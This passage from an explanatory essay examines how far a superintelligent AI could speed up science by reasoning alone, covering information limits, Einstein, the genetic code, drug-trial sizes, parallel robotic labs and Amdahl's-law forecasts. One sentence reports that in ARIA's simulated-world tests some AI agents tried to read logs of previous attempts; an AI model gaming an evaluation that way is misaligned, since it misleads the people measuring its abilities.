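These minimums are far below the number of tests laboratories run now. A chemist who tried the recipes one at a time would need 500,000 tests on average. Better reasoning can eliminate many of those tests, first by ruling out candidates in advance. Cutting the list to a thousand recipes lowers the minimum from 20 tests to 10.

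Better reasoning can also find more informative tests, but only if the material allows them. The ideal first test would mix half a million recipes in one flask and check whether any of them works, but in practice the ingredients would interfere with one another. Biologists can test thousands of mutant cells in one experiment by growing them together and sequencing the survivors.

The limit also helps Yudkowsky's side. The equations of general relativity would probably fit into a kilobyte of computer code, which is about 8,000 bits, and a photograph holds millions. A photograph therefore has enough bits, but most of them have nothing to do with the question, and Yudkowsky concedes that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

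titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, applied this to the falling apple in 2023. Newton's law says that apples attract each other, but two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other billions of times more weakly than a gentle breeze pushes them. In ten seconds each would move about a billionth of a metre, far less than a webcam can see. Henry Cavendish measured that sort of force in the 1790s with lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and a case to keep out the wind. The two pictures that titotal used as examples, an apple and some grass, came from computer animations, and neither program contained a law of universal gravitation.

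This reply takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would think the right theory likely, but he wrote only that the AI would be considering it. That weaker claim may be right, since a powerful enough reasoner could list every simple law. But a long list is no use for building anything until some observation shows which law is right.

### Theories from little data

General relativity is still the best case for Yudkowsky's view. In 1915 Einstein had very little evidence that Newton's theory was wrong, mainly that Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's law predicts. Zahavy (2026) points out in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein had too little data to reach the theory by generalising from many examples, so he had to guess the principles first.

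He built them on earlier observations, though. The 43 arcseconds came from generations of astronomers with telescopes, and special relativity, his starting point, grew out of experiments on light and electricity. He also had a competitor in Gunnar Nordström, whose 1913 theory of gravity was consistent with special relativity too but predicted that gravity does not bend light. Mercury's orbit already counted against Nordström's theory, and in 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun and found that their light did bend. Reasoning had reduced the question to a few inexpensive observations, but astronomers still had to make them.

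Zahavy also claims that language models are structurally incapable of this sort of guess. The evidence so far is weak. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes a model that an independent researcher, Michael Hla, trained only on pre-1900 text. Given the results that led to quantum theory, the model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the right idea. Another group trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law, and it learned a different wrong law of gravity for each system.

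Both models were specialised research projects, so their failures show little about today's best systems, let alone a far more capable one. In May 2026, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT who worked on the planetary model, called the disproof a real conceptual advance because it introduced small new abstractions. There is no obvious reason why an AI could not introduce larger ones.

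This ability is hard to test cleanly. The creators of another historical model, with a cutoff of 1930, found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because later text had slipped into its training data. ARIA (2026), a British research-funding agency, instead puts AI agents in simulated worlds whose hidden rules they must discover. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts.

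### Facts that nobody could work out

The history of the genetic code shows how good reasoning can go wrong without data. Cells read genes three letters at a time. Four letters make 64 possible triplets, but proteins use only 20 amino acids. In 1957 Francis Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed an elegant explanation. They assumed that the code prevents cells from misreading a gene by starting at the wrong letter. That rules out AAA, CCC, GGG and UUU, because a run of one letter looks the same from any starting point. The other 60 triplets fall into 20 groups of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, and each group can supply only one usable triplet, so the theory gave exactly 20 amino acids.

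The 1957 theory of the genetic code was wrong. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added RNA made only of the letter U to a cell-free extract, and the extract produced a chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. UUU, which the theory had forbidden, is one of the triplets for phenylalanine. Evolution had settled on one workable code out of an enormous number, and no principle known in 1957 could have identified it.

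A far more capable AI would probably have noticed that the assumption was shaky and proposed Nirenberg's experiment sooner. If it had had the sequences of a few genes and their proteins, it could have worked out the code by lining them up, without new experiments. So an AI does not always need new data, but someone must already have made a relevant observation.

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, fits this pattern. It does in seconds what used to take a doctoral student years. But Duraisamy estimates in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) that producing the measured structures it learned from took about 100,000 student-years.

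Physical constants, such as the strength of the electromagnetic force, are a clearer case of something that has to be measured, because the equations work with any value. Each extra decimal digit adds about 3.3 bits of information that must come from an instrument. Sometimes a theory lets people calculate one constant from others. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell calculated the speed of electromagnetic waves from electrical and magnetic measurements. The result was so close to the measured speed of light that he concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. A future theory might let people calculate more of today's constants, but it would itself need testing.

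Even with a perfect theory, an AI would still have to compute what the theory predicts. Anandkumar notes that solving the Schrödinger equation exactly for a molecule with about 100 electrons would take longer than the age of the universe with current methods. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner avoids this problem only because he imagines it with infinite computing power. A real AI would have to use approximations and check them, as people do, though its approximations would probably be far better.

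His story has a similar gap. Its people need very little data to understand the pictures, but they need the aliens' laboratories to use what they learn. They catch up with the aliens by reading physics papers that report the aliens' experiments, and they overpower them by sending orders to the aliens' protein laboratories.

### How long a trial has to take

Waiting times are hardest to shorten in medicine. Tomašev and colleagues put the cost of bringing a new drug to market at about $2.6 billion and say testing can take a decade. After inflation, the cost per approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, even though computers have become much better at designing drugs.

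Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so detecting their benefit takes huge numbers of patients. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose half of patients with a disease survive for two years on the standard treatment, and death rates stay constant over time. The table shows roughly how many patients a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement.

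| Survival at two years with the new drug | Patients, if the trial lasts two years | Patients, if the trial lasts six months |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 790 | 2,500 |
| 90% | 40 | 150 |

Testing a much more effective drug takes about a twentieth as many patients, and a trial can finish sooner if it recruits more people. An AI that designed excellent drugs would therefore speed up trials without any change to the rules. The Covid vaccines, which worked very well, received approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks about two months would have been enough.

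A six-month trial cannot show whether a drug's benefit lasts for five years or whether the drug damages the heart in the third year. The number of available patients is also limited. Tomašev and colleagues expect that personalised treatments, which AI should make easier to design, will divide patients into smaller groups and make each trial harder to fill.

Ageing is the extreme case because the outcome that matters takes decades to appear. One participant in the debate over *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a superintelligence could not run long human trials in a few years. They still expect it to learn a great deal from trillions of tiny experiments on chips and from worms, which live only a few weeks. Such experiments could find promising drugs quickly, but they would not show that the drugs work in people, since many treatments that help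 animals fail in humans.

Amodei hopes for a reliable biomarker, such as a blood test that predicts how long someone will live. Researchers could look for one without waiting, by analysing stored blood from people who have since died. That would show which measurements predict death under ordinary conditions, but it would not prove that a drug which improves those measurements also lengthens life, because the drug might change the blood without changing whatever causes ageing. To find out, researchers would have to give the drug to people and wait to see whether they lived longer.

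### What more laboratories can do about waiting

If the list of candidates is complete, the experiments can run at the same time. A chemist could number the million recipes in binary, use each of the 20 tests to check one digit of the right recipe's number, and run all 20 on the same day, again assuming that the material allows such tests.

Running experiments in parallel is harder when each result determines the next question. Suppose a biologist needs ten yes-or-no experiments in a row, and each takes a month because cells have to grow. A laboratory with spare capacity could run the first experiment together with both possible follow-ups. That takes three experiments instead of two, but finishes two steps in a month. Repeating this would complete the project in five months with 15 experiments, instead of ten months with 10.

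Shortening the project further soon requires far more experiments. Finishing in one month would take 1,023 experiments to cover every possible sequence of results, or about 2.4 million if each experiment had five possible outcomes. The laboratory would also have to plan every follow-up in advance, which it can't do for results it didn't anticipate. No number of robots would bring the project below one month without faster cells or a quicker measurement.

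A thousand new robotic laboratories would shorten many projects, but the first few parallel experiments would save far more time than the last few. DeBardeleben adds that such laboratories suit work with standard samples and instruments but do little for research that depends on a unique telescope, a rare event or a field season. He also recommends reserving some capacity for experiments that could disprove the main assumptions, since a fast system that starts from a wrong assumption would otherwise use all its time refining it.

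However, some waiting times can be shortened, and Kelly gives this too little weight. Amodei thinks most progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells. He argues that scientists could have made many of these discoveries earlier. They first saw CRISPR's repeats in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn the system into a gene editor. Better tools can also cut the cost of experiments enormously, as happened with DNA sequencing. An AI that invented such tools would speed up experiments, though it would first have to build and test them.

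### What follows for forecasts

Duraisamy uses Amdahl's law, which also limits a laboratory's speed-up, to estimate how much AI could speed up different fields. He guesses that AI could handle 90% of what slows down pure mathematics, which would make progress at most ten times faster. For commercial aviation he guesses 30%, which gives a speed-up of at most about 1.4 times, because someone still has to build prototypes, fly them for thousands of hours and satisfy regulators. He offers these percentages only as illustrations, and acknowledges that the law treats them as fixed when AI might change them.

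Mathematics and computing do seem to be moving first. DeBardeleben tracks records in the degree–diameter problem, which asks for the largest possible network when each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a few steps of each other. He counted 192 record replacements in 2026 up to 7 October, affecting 80 of the 126 cases in a public table. He warns that the data for earlier years are incomplete, so the count doesn't prove that AI caused the rise. In October OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. Reading and checking so many results may become the slow part even in mathematics.

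Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years once such an AI exists, or about ten times the normal speed. He doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one, because some experiments have to follow others. By Duraisamy's formula, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to remove 90% of the delays in biology, the same share Duraisamy guesses for pure mathematics. That seems implausible for any single project, but Amodei's forecast doesn't depend on it, because he expects many independent projects to run side by side. Ten times as many projects would produce ten times as many discoveries, even if each took as long as before.

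The forecast holds only if there are also enough laboratory benches, mice and volunteers for all of them, and if trials get shorter. If every treatment still needed ten years of testing, even the first one the new AI designed would not reach patients until the end of Amodei's ten years. He assumes testing will take about one year from start to finish, which is plausible for drugs with large, quick effects but much less so for preventing dementia.

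Regulators and hospitals would have to move at that speed too. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), an economist's reply on Marginal Revolution, forecasts slower progress than Amodei does, on the grounds that human failings, institutions and laws constrain it more than he allows.
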